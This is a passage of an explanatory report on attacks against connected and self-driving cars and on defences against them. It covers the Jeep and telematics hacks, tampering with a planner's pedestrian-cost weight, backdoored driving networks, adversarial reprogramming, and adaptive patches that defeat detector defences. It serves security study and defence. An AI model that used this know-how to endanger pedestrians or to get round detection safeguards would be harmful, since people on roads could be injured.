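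The mobile network operator blocked long-range access to all the vehicles within two days of the article, and owners didn't have to do anything. Updating the cars took much longer because owners had to install the new software from a USB drive or visit a dealer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017, when about 19,000 remained. Over-the-air updates would have been faster, but attackers could also use them to send malicious software to a whole fleet.

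The radio's supplier, Harman, also sold equipment to Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen. NHTSA concluded that those cars did not have the same weakness, according to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*. Audi told the agency that it kept online services on a separate hardware module, with a gateway between them and the vehicle's systems. Someone who breaks into the entertainment system of a car designed this way still has to get through the gateway to reach the brakes.

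In 2015, the industry also created a centre for sharing information about attacks. According to the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the centre now has more than 60 members, and manufacturers invite outside researchers to report weaknesses, sometimes for a reward. Membership figures don't show whether cars have become harder to attack. Miller and Valasek, who had criticised the industry, were working for General Motors when they looked back on the case in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (2025).

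### Compromises in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent case to replacing a fleet's software is an audit that the security company Kaspersky presented in 2025. The company's researchers remotely gained access to all of an unnamed manufacturer's connected vehicles, according to IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025). They could load modified software onto the unit that connects each car to the manufacturer, and from there they reached systems including the engine and transmission. Kaspersky said an attacker could force a gear change or turn off the engine while the car was moving.

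Kaspersky sells security products, and outsiders can't check its claim about an unnamed manufacturer. IT-Online also describes the control over critical functions as potential, so it is unclear whether anyone tried it on a moving car. Even so, the case is more worrying than the Jeep case in one respect. The route into the cars began with a contractor's systems, so a manufacturer that secures its own computers well may still depend on another company's passwords.

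Sam Curry and Shubham Shah reported a different kind of access in November 2026. By taking over customers' accounts at two unnamed carmakers, they could track cars, unlock them, and start and stop their engines. The commands could reach cars in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık*. The researchers could not control the steering, brakes or acceleration during a drive, according to Sada El-Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*. Such access is useful to a thief or a stalker but would be of little use for endangering a pedestrian.

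A security firm in Budapest also took over parts of a Volkswagen ID.4. The firm controlled the heating, wipers and sunroof, tracked the car, and recorded a conversation inside it (Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*). An attacker would have to be within Bluetooth range, and someone would have to accept the connection. Volkswagen said the safety of its customers and vehicles had never been at risk.

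How long these companies took to fix a weakness depended largely on where it was. The two carmakers in Curry and Shah's research corrected their servers in about two hours, and owners didn't need to update anything. Volkswagen took 18 months to begin sending updates to hundreds of thousands of cars. In the Jeep recall, the network block took two days and the vehicle updates took two years.

A growing share of automotive vulnerabilities seem to be outside the car. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 reported automotive vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024. The share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since an earlier period, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. The study covers only reported vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how many cars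 attackers have compromised.

### How a planner uses a pedestrian's position

A car can't avoid a woman on the road unless it knows where she is. But her position by itself doesn't tell the car to keep away from her. That comes from the planner's objective, which in simplified form is to find the path with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{path}^{*} = \arg\min_{\text{path}} \Big[\, C_{\text{journey}}(\text{path}) + w\, C_{\text{people}}(\text{path}) \Big]$$

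Here $C_{\text{journey}}$ includes delay and discomfort, $C_{\text{people}}$ rises as a path comes closer to a person, and $w$ is the weight given to $C_{\text{people}}$. When $w$ is large, the car brakes or steers around her, but when $w = 0$, the planner chooses the same path whether or not she is there, even if the detector finds her in every frame. A different objective could use her position for another purpose.

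Someone who can rewrite the planner therefore doesn't need an adversarial example. The attack doesn't depend on a pattern working in rain or transferring to an unknown model. A second sensor or better recognition doesn't protect against it, since the car has already located the woman. Better recognition could even make a tampered car more dangerous.

An independent braking system might still protect the pedestrian. The Volvo in Tempe had one, but Uber switched it off while its own software was driving. To be useful against tampering, such a system would need its own sensors and software, and a design that prevents the main computer from disabling it. This last condition matters because the researchers in the Jeep case could reach the brakes through the car's internal network.

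In an end-to-end system there may be no separate $w$ to change. An attacker would have to retrain or replace the whole network, which takes more skill and data. The replacement could contain a backdoor like those planted in training, and an inspector couldn't find it by reading the network's parameters. However, any change to a file changes its digital fingerprint, so a manufacturer that has the original can easily detect the replacement. Comparing fingerprints wouldn't reveal a backdoor planted before release, because the manufacturer's own copy would contain it too.

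### Adversarial reprogramming

Tampering changes the software and can leave the input alone. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker changes only the input, yet makes an unaltered model perform a task for which nobody trained it. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, introduced the idea and expressed it as

$$h_g\big(f(h_f(\tilde{x}))\big) = g(\tilde{x})$$

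where $f$ is the existing model and $g$ the task the attacker wants done. The function $h_f$ places the attacker's data $\tilde{x}$ inside a computed pattern, and $h_g$ translates the model's answer into an answer to the new task.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers used classifiers trained to name objects and animals to count white squares in a small picture. They put the picture in the middle of a pattern that took up more than 98% of the image and read each classifier's first ten labels as the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares. Six classifiers counted correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of cases. With other patterns, they recognised handwritten digits in 95% to 98% of cases and correctly sorted small photographs into ten classes in 59% to 69%. Adversarial training, a common defence in which the developer includes adversarial examples in the training data, did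 not make one classifier any harder to reprogram for digits.

Reprogramming requires a model in which the pattern and the picture interact. It can't come from small changes adding up, as in the simple "person" score with 10,000 pixels. In a linear model like that one, the pattern adds the same amount to the score whatever picture is in the middle, so it can favour one answer but can't change how the model processes the squares.

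Elsayed and colleagues tested image classifiers, not driving systems. They needed the models' parameters and exact control of the input, which someone beside the road wouldn't have. They also got smaller and nearly invisible patterns to work, though less accurately. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) reports that later studies reprogrammed models to handle quite different types of data. In the squares experiment, the attacker could decide that "white shark" meant three, but a car's planner interprets the detector's output in a fixed way that the attacker can't change through the input. A reprogrammed detector might do some computation for the attacker, but to control the car, its answers would also have to produce the desired manoeuvre. An ordinary hiding attack would be a much simpler way to endanger a pedestrian.

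### Signed updates and insiders

The usual protection against replaced software is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes a fingerprint $H(m)$ of the software $m$ and signs it with a secret key $k_s$. The car has a matching public key $k_p$ and installs the software only if the check succeeds:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_s, H(m)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_p, H(m), s) = \text{valid}$$

Changing even one character of $m$ changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly produce a new signature without the secret key. Secure start-up repeats the check whenever the computer is switched on, so it also detects software altered after installation.

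A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key approved the software, but it does not show what the software does. An insider who can sign software, or an outsider who has stolen that insider's credentials, is therefore much harder to stop than an attacker who cannot sign.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open when an insider can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Installing software from someone without the key | The car accepts the insider's software as genuine |
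| Secure start-up | Running software altered after installation | The insider's software passes the check every time |
| Protected keys | Copying the key out of secure hardware | The insider can use the key without copying it |
| Staged release | Sending a faulty update to every car at once | The fault may not show in the first cars |
| Rollback | Leaving a bad version in use | People may be hurt before anyone notices |

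Staged release works well against faults that appear often. Suppose a manufacturer sends an update to 1,000 cars and watches them for three days before releasing it to the rest. If the update causes one dangerous event per 100 car-days, the manufacturer should see about 30. If it causes one per 10,000 car-days, the chance of seeing any is only about 26% ($1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.26$). An insider could also make the dangerous behaviour depend on a place or a date that the trial doesn't cover.

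Even without an insider, an attacker can bring back a weakness that the manufacturer has already fixed if the car accepts any correctly signed older version. Many systems therefore prevent rollback by rejecting versions older than the one installed. But then the manufacturer can't simply restore the last good version after a bad update, and may have to sign it again under a new version number.

Manufacturers can reduce the insider's power by requiring two people to approve each signature. They can also have a separate team build the software from the reviewed source code and check that the fingerprints match. These controls are less helpful for a trained model. Reviewers can't read millions of parameters the way they read a program, so two honest people could approve a model with a backdoor because it had passed all its tests. A second training run usually produces different parameters, so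 the fingerprints may not match even if nobody has tampered with the model. Neither control helps if the company's own management decides to release harmful software.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes industry practice against attacks such as false messages on a car's internal network as relatively mature, and attacks on vision as the newer problem. This is probably true of what engineers know how to do, but Kaspersky's audit, if accurate, suggests that at least one manufacturer wasn't doing it in 2025.

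### Simpler means and larger scale

There is a serious argument that hardly anyone would bother with these attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked why someone who wanted self-driving cars to crash at a junction would design a subtle sticker for the stop sign when they could put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method always works, in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The criticism came from within the field, as co-author Goodfellow had helped develop the gradient-sign method.

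The same reasoning applies to attacks on people. Someone who wants to hit a pedestrian can use an ordinary car, and attackers have driven cars and lorries into crowds. An adversarial shirt or a laser is expensive and unreliable by comparison.

However, Gilmer and colleagues were mainly criticising research on defences against tiny changes to images, and their stop sign example concerns one junction. Their argument is weaker for an attack on a fleet. Suppose an attack on a single car has a 50% chance of working, and an attack on a fleet of a million cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of cars affected is 0.5 for the single attack and 100 for the fleet attack, so someone who cares about total harm would worry more about the fleet attack, even though it is far less likely to succeed. These figures are invented, and many of the affected cars would be parked or nowhere near a pedestrian,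 but the Jeep weakness did affect more than a million vehicles.

A remote attacker may also be harder to identify than a driver, who is at the scene and may be injured or arrested there. Investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's data, and an attacker who controlled a car's software might be able to alter such data. A remote attack could therefore appeal to a government or criminal group that wanted to deny responsibility.

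But an attack on a large fleet is hard to keep secret, because many similar crashes in one model would soon make people suspect the software. The manufacturer or network operator could then cut off access centrally, as happened with the Jeeps. The attacker would probably get one chance, so a group with a political or military aim is a more plausible attacker than anyone hoping to profit repeatedly. Thieves have a reason to look for weaknesses that let them unlock and start cars, but they gain nothing from hurting pedestrians.

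### Official findings on hacking and injuries

NHTSA requested a recall over the Jeep weakness before anyone had reported an injury. Its later inquiry looked for real attacks, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) lists no crashes, injuries or deaths. The agency reviewed 30 complaints and reports of theft or odd behaviour that owners thought was, or might be, due to hacking. Owners or the company submitted 26 of them after the Wired article. Most concerned features such as the radio, navigation or air conditioning, but three described stalled engines and one a sudden acceleration. NHTSA did not confirm hacking in any of them.

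That inquiry covered about 1.4 million vehicles and ended in January 2016, so it can't rule out attacks on other cars or since then. Researchers who experimented with printed patterns, sensors, written signs and backdoors didn't report any injured pedestrians either, but they took care to use mannequins, simulators and private roads. A real attack on recognition might be hard to identify from crash records, because the car's data could look much the same whether the detector missed a person by accident or because of a pattern on their clothes.

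## How well defences protect a detector

Developers can train a detector on attacks, remove suspicious patches from the image, or run several detectors and compare their answers. In a 2026 test, a defence that compared detectors cut the success rate of patches on people from 59–69% to 9–17%, but the attacker had not designed the patches to defeat it. Researchers can also prove that a patch cannot hide certain objects. For patches placed on the object itself, the best-known proof covers only about a tenth of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a set of road images.

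### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each training image as harmfully as the rules allow:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Finding the inner maximum is the same problem the attacker solves with the gradient methods described earlier. In practice, for each batch of images, the developer alters the images to fool the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the resulting errors.

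The method makes training take much more computation. If the attack takes ten steps, each image needs about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method can make a model less accurate on ordinary images. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Mean average precision fell from 56.2% to 53.9% when they trained a detector on patches attached to people. The trained detector still runs as fast as before, which is an advantage in a car.

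A larger problem is that the protection depends on which attacks are in $S$. Wu and colleagues trained another detector on patched stop signs. Patches hid stop signs from the new detector in 9% to 19% of images, compared with 38% to 85% for the original. Against patches on people, the new detector failed in 65% to 68% of images, no better than the original's 59% to 69%. A developer could include people, signs and cars in the training, but would still have to anticipate the patch's shape and position. *IPG* (2025) points out that a detector allows so many patch positions that computing a new patch at every training step is impractical.

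### Image benchmarks and road scenes

A good score on a standard robustness test for image classifiers is weak evidence that a defence will protect a detector on the road. In these tests, each image usually has one main object, every pixel is changed slightly, and the score is the number of correct labels. A detector in a car has to find several people quickly, some only a few dozen pixels tall, and it processes many images of each person. An attacker's patch can also have any colours within its area.

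Detector tests are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues found that studies use different detectors, images, measures and target objects, and that many attacks have no public code. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues add that tests on still images rarely show how a detection error affects planning and control.

### Filtering images and removing patches

The simplest defences process the image before the detector receives it. Median blurring, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated odd pixels but keeps most edges. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the share of stop signs detected after a gradient-sign attack from 61% to 75%. Blurring barely helped the driver-assistance model whose distance estimates they had attacked. For vehicles within 20 metres, it reduced the average error in those estimates from 18.3 to 17.6 metres.

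Randomly resizing and padding the image worked much better against the strongest attack on that model, cutting the error from 34.5 to 5.0 metres. But on images altered only by random noise, it raised the average error for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away from 0.14 to about 24 metres. A car that used this defence all the time would be better protected against a rare attack but would make large errors in everyday driving.

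Other defences look for the patch itself and cover it up. Some use a model trained to find patches, while others look for regions that have unusually sharp changes or don't resemble ordinary images. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 31%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%.

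Results differed greatly between patches, which the averages do not show. For the hardest combination of patch and detector, precision was 56% with NutNet and 41% with PAD. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 400 metres. NutNet was among the faster methods.

NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped the most attacks despite being only average at locating patches. A defence may not need to find a patch's exact outline, since covering part of the patch can be enough to disrupt its pattern. Covering too much can hide the person. Developers should therefore measure whether the detector finds the person, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, rather than how well the defence finds the patch.

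Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres away. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A pattern on the back of someone walking along the road could face an approaching car at such an angle.

### AdROD

AdROD, the defence Wu and colleagues designed, tries to deny the attacker a fixed model to aim at. It starts with an ordinary detector and generates variants of it from random numbers. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, a second network called a HyperNetwork turns the random numbers into two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the variant uses

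$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

If $\Theta$ is a 256 × 256 matrix, it contains 65,536 weights. Wu and colleagues gave $B$ four columns and $A$ four rows, so the HyperNetwork would have to produce only 2,048 numbers for that layer. The smaller output makes it practical to generate new variants for every frame.

Varying the weights alone did not protect the detector enough, because a patch that fooled one variant often fooled the others. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, in an order set by the same random numbers, and trains each variant to work with its own shuffling. In a test on stop signs, the attack success rate was 73% against the original detector, 61% with varied weights alone, 50% with shuffling alone and 20% with both. The system kept every box that any of these variants found, so it also produced more false detections, and mean average precision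 fell from 56% to 42%.

AdROD-I, the version that runs continuously, recovers most of that accuracy by using disagreement between ten variants. A patch tends to fool only some of the variants, whereas they usually agree more about a false box on an ordinary image. AdROD-I keeps the high-confidence boxes, adds a few low-confidence boxes on which the variants disagree most, and merges these with the original detector's boxes. Its mean average precision was 54.1%, two points below the undefended detector's.

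AdROD-II relies on consistency over time. It normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. Someone who walks out of view usually disappears gradually, but a patch that takes effect can make a bounding box vanish at once. If an object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II runs the variants one after another until one finds it again.

Wu and colleagues assume two kinds of attacker. The weak attacker designs the patch against the original detector. The strong attacker also knows how AdROD works and has access to the HyperNetwork, but does not know the random numbers it will use on the road. The tests of person detection used only the weak attacker, with patches added digitally to 426 photographs from COCO. An attack counted as successful if the detector missed the person, used the wrong label or placed the box badly.

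| Defence | Rectangular patch | Square patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 58.7% |
| JPEG compression | 67.4% | 56.7% |
| Smoothing of sharp changes (LGS) | 56.3% | 29.8% |
| Patch removal (SAC) | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| AdROD-I | 17.2% | 8.8% |

SAC worked well against the square patch but hardly at all against the rectangular one, so testing only square patches would have made it look much better than it is. AdROD-I did best against both. Its training used no attacks, which probably helps explain why its protection carried over from one shape to the other.

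Both versions of AdROD slow the detector during an attack, which matters for judging these results. On a small computer designed for vehicles and robots, the original detector processed 66.9 frames a second and AdROD-I only 5.4. At 50 km/h, a car with AdROD-I would travel about 2.6 metres between results. AdROD-II processed 68.7 frames a second when nothing was wrong and an average of 13.9 during an attack. Wu and colleagues say this average meets a common deadline of 100 milliseconds, but running all ten variants would take roughly 200 milliseconds.

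The encouraging figures for people therefore come from the slow version. Wu and colleagues could not test AdROD-II on the same photographs because it needs video. AdROD-II can also recover only an object that the detector has already found at least once, which could matter for pedestrians. If a person wearing a pattern that works immediately stepped out from behind a van, the detector would never have found them, so AdROD-II could not recover them.

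The tests on roads and in a simulator used stop signs. On a private road, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. In recordings from another organisation's vehicle, with a wider camera view, the patch succeeded in 22% to 35% of frames, compared with 72% to 76% without a defence. In the simulator, cars with either version stopped for every altered sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed a stop because it had too few frames to track the sign.

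### Attacks designed to defeat the defence

A patch made for an undefended detector is an easy test for a defence. Suppose software $D$ cleans each image before passing it to the detector $f$. An ordinary attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that causes errors in $f(x+\delta)$. An adaptive attacker knows about the cleaning and solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(f(D(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

where $L$ measures the error in the final output. The search now favours patterns that $D$ fails to recognise or that still work after cleaning. If the defence is random, the attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many random choices, much as earlier researchers designed printed patterns to work from many viewpoints.

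Many published defences failed this test because their designers had shown only that they stopped existing attacks. A defence that detects sharp edges may stop every patch in a collection because those patches all have sharp edges, but an attacker need not use them. Some defences also include steps, such as rounding pixel values, that give the attacker's search no useful gradient. The attack then fails in the laboratory even though a harmful pattern exists, and an attacker who replaces such a step with a smooth approximation may find it.

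In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, although defences with complex or random models resisted them relatively well. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of physical clothing can defeat several defences, so an attacker may not need to know which defence a car uses.

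Wu and colleagues gave their strong attacker different amounts of information about AdROD to use in designing patches for stop signs. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for the weak attacker. A second adaptive attack was designed to make the variants agree with one another so that AdROD-I would not detect the patch, but it was less successful.

These results are promising, but the attacks may not have been as strong as possible. Increasing the number of variants the attacker practised on from two to ten made the attack weaker, even though more practice should give a better idea of what the defence will do. The resulting patches also fooled the original, undefended detector in only 22% to 33% of images, compared with 73% for the weak attacker's patches. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fooling so many variants at once. It could also mean that their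 search missed the best patches, in which case someone with more computing time or a better method might do considerably more damage.

### Proving that a patch cannot hide an object

Certified robustness avoids this uncertainty by proving a result for every possible pattern. *DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first such proof for hiding attacks on detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) then introduced a much more effective method. It works with any ordinary detector and, unlike formal verification of a network, doesn't analyse the detector's internal calculations.

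ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and then the other, which produces 120 masked images, and runs the detector on each. If the image contains one patch, any line that doesn't cross the patch produces one masked image in which the patch is completely covered. The attacker cannot influence the detector's output for that image.

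If a woman is standing beside a poster with an adversarial pattern, the software can mask the poster's side of a vertical line between them without covering any of her. If the pattern is on her chest, the mask has to cover much of her too. Masking everything above a horizontal line below the pattern may leave only her hips and legs for the detector to recognise her from.

The software then combines the boxes from the masked images with those from the full image. Without filtering, the same woman could produce dozens of overlapping boxes. ObjectSeeker therefore deletes a masked-image box if more than 60% of it lies inside a full-image box with the same label, and merges similar boxes among the rest. The proof has to allow for the possibility that an attacker uses the patch to create a false box that causes a correct one to be deleted.

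Let $b$ be the woman's true box, $b_m$ a box that the detector finds after a mask has covered the patch, and $\tau = 0.6$ the limit for deletion. Any box that causes $b_m$ to be deleted must cover more than 60% of it. Even if that overlap includes all of $b_m$ that lies outside the woman, the remaining overlap covers at least this share of her:

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|}$$

Vertical bars denote area, and $b_m \setminus b$ is the part of $b_m$ outside $b$. If $b_m$ covers the lower half of the woman and nothing else, the result is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so some final box must cover at least 30% of her. Merging boxes can only enlarge the covered area.

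To certify the woman in a test image, the researchers check every position the patch could take. For each one, they look for a mask that covers the patch and leaves a box for which this share is above zero. If every position has such a mask, no patch of that size and shape can hide her, even if the attacker knows everything about ObjectSeeker.

### What the certificate covers

In the main tests, the certificate covers one square patch that fills 1% of the image. It guarantees that at least one box will have the correct label and overlap the object, however slightly, so a box covering the entire image would satisfy it. It doesn't guarantee that the box will be accurately positioned, that a tracker would accept it, or that the car would brake.

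The table shows the share of all labelled objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify with one of their two detectors. KITTI contains road scenes with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, while VOC and COCO contain general photographs. A patch counts as far away if it is more than a tenth of the image's width and height from the object.

| Images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to the object | Patch on the object |
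|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

On KITTI, DetectorGuard had certified 24%, 8% and 0.7%, without guaranteeing the correct label, so ObjectSeeker's results are a large improvement. ObjectSeeker also reduced the detector's precision on ordinary KITTI images by only 0.3 percentage points. Its result for distant patches is useful against a poster or roadside sign, but only the last column applies to adversarial clothing.

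Xiang and colleagues give no separate figure for pedestrians. The pedestrian figure may well be below 10.3%, because they found that smaller objects are generally harder to certify, and a pedestrian usually takes up less of a road image than a car does.

A patch covering 1% of the image is very large for a piece of clothing. In a 1920 by 1080 image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it is 144 pixels on each side, the size of a board 1.44 metres on each side held ten metres away. Such a board could cover most of a person, and no detector can find a person who is hidden from the camera. At the same distance, the 40-centimetre patch from 2019 would fill less than 0.1% of the image. ObjectSeeker could probably certify more people against a patch that small, though the published tests start at 1%. A pattern covering a whole outfit would be harder to certify against, because a mask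 that hid it would also hide most of the wearer.

The guarantee for one patch doesn't extend to two. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images and certified 5% of objects when the patches could be on them. They checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions, so the 5% is an estimate rather than a complete proof.

The check for whether a pedestrian is covered also can't be run on the road, because it requires the person's true bounding box and the size of the patch. Researchers have both for a labelled test image, but a car in traffic has neither. A manufacturer could therefore certify a share of its test set, but could not promise that a particular pedestrian would be detected.

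ObjectSeeker may or may not protect objects outside that share. In Wu and colleagues' tests on people, patches still succeeded in 52% of images with the rectangular design and 34% with the square one. These results are consistent with the proof, which covers only certified objects and allows badly placed boxes that Wu and colleagues counted as failures.

Running a detector on so many masked images takes time. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker took 97 times as long as the detector alone. On the computer they used for AdROD, that would be about 1.4 seconds per image, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds by using ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors, and still certified nearly as many objects against distant patches. A carmaker would have to justify that much hardware for a defence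 that protects few people against patterns on their own clothes, when a second sensor might protect more of them.

More recent research on masking includes *CertMask* (2025), which looks for sets of masks with the best possible coverage, and *MRCert* (2026), which aims to certify, while a model is in use, images that already contain a patch. Such certification would address one of ObjectSeeker's main limitations if it worked for detectors and ran fast enough for a car.

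## Can it be proved that a driving model will not target people?

Nobody can prove today that a whole driving model will not target people, mainly because nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. Verification software can prove narrower claims, such as that small changes to a particular image won't make a detector lose an object. In 2026 the best program proved this in 66 of 72 cases, using a simplified detector and images only 52 pixels wide. Cryptographers have also shown that a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in some simple models so well that no feasible inspection would find it. Engineers can prove more about simple components that limit what the model can make the car do.

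### What a proof would have to say

A proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the software must do. For a model $f$ that decides when to brake, it might read

$$f(x) = \text{brake} \quad \text{for every image } x \in P$$

where $P$ is the set of all images that show a person in the car's path. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, and no known formula picks out the lists that show a person, who might be in a wheelchair, half hidden by a van or blurred by rain. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector and wouldn't need a trained model.

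"Will not target people" is even harder to specify. An engineer could require the car to respond the same way no matter who is in front of it, although this alone would not rule out a car that hit everyone. Checking the requirement means comparing the model's outputs for two images that differ only in the person. A specification language released in 2026 can express comparisons between two runs of a network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest for verification software. But someone would still have to define, in pixels, what it means to replace one person with another without changing the rest of the scene.

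Researchers therefore usually start with an image $x_0$ that a human has already labelled, and try to prove a claim about images close to it:

$$\text{if } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } f \text{ still reports the person in } x$$

The proof covers a vast number of images, but they all look nearly the same. When the woman in the picture takes a step, many pixels along her outline change by much more than $\varepsilon$, so the proof no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if she puts on a yellow helmet. A model could have a backdoor that a helmet triggers and still pass this test on every image without a helmet.

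Some researchers use an image-generating network in place of the missing definition. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly across whole ranges of these five numbers, so a proof covers every image the generator can draw from those ranges. A similar proof for pedestrians would leave out anyone the generator couldn't draw, and a generator trained on ordinary street images might never draw the trigger.

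### How a verifier works

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which compute $\max(0, z)$. They leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network with two pixels and two such units is enough to show why proofs are difficult:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 1 - 2h_1 - 2h_2$$

Suppose $y$ is the score for "person", both pixels start at 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.2. Each pixel then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the engineer wants to prove that $y$ stays above zero.

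The simplest method works out the lowest and highest value each unit can have. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does $h_2$. If both were 0.4, the score would be

$$1 - 2(0.4) - 2(0.4) = -0.6$$

This is below zero, so the method can't prove the claim, even though the claim is true. The unit $h_1$ is positive only if $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, and $h_2$ only if $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, so they can never both be 0.4. The lowest possible score is $1 - 2(0.4) = 0.2$. So a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

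The leading programs get better results by bounding each unit with a straight line, which preserves some of the connection between units. If $z = x_1 - x_2$, then $h_1$ is at most $0.5z + 0.2$, and $h_2$ is at most $-0.5z + 0.2$. When the program adds the two lines, $z$ cancels out, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 0.4, which gives the correct minimum of 0.2.

The lines rarely fit this well in a large network. If they leave the answer uncertain, the program splits the problem into cases. Here it could consider $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ separately. One unit is zero in each case, and even the simplest method then finds the minimum of 0.2. But each unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is far too many to check.

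### Worst-case difficulty

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that avoids checking most of these cases. It also proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. An efficient method that worked for every such network would also efficiently solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

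The problem is this hard because ReLU units can represent logic. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - A - B - C)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. A network can combine many such conditions, so deciding whether any input breaks a specification can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle.

This result concerns the hardest networks, and verifiers often do much better in practice. Katz and colleagues tested their program on prototype networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

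### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that ranked seven programs on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 programs and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both times. In the main part of the 2026 contest, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which are inputs that break the specification. The table shows its results on some of the problems.

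| Network | Claim to prove | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | The advice meets set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | At least one box still identifies the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Road sign classifiers | The label stays the same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | The label stays the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | The label stays the same | 27 | 11 | 22 |

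The YOLO result is the closest to pedestrian detection, but the network was much smaller than the original YOLOv2, and its images were only 52 pixels across. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 42 pixels high at a distance of 40 metres. If that image were shrunk to 52 pixels across, the person would be about one pixel high. The verifiers had an average of five minutes per question, so they could check a model before release but not while a car was moving.

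Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 claims tested on it covered changes to only a single pixel. The road sign classifiers are far smaller, yet the winning program proved none of the 45 claims about them. It found counterexamples to 36, so most of the claims were false.

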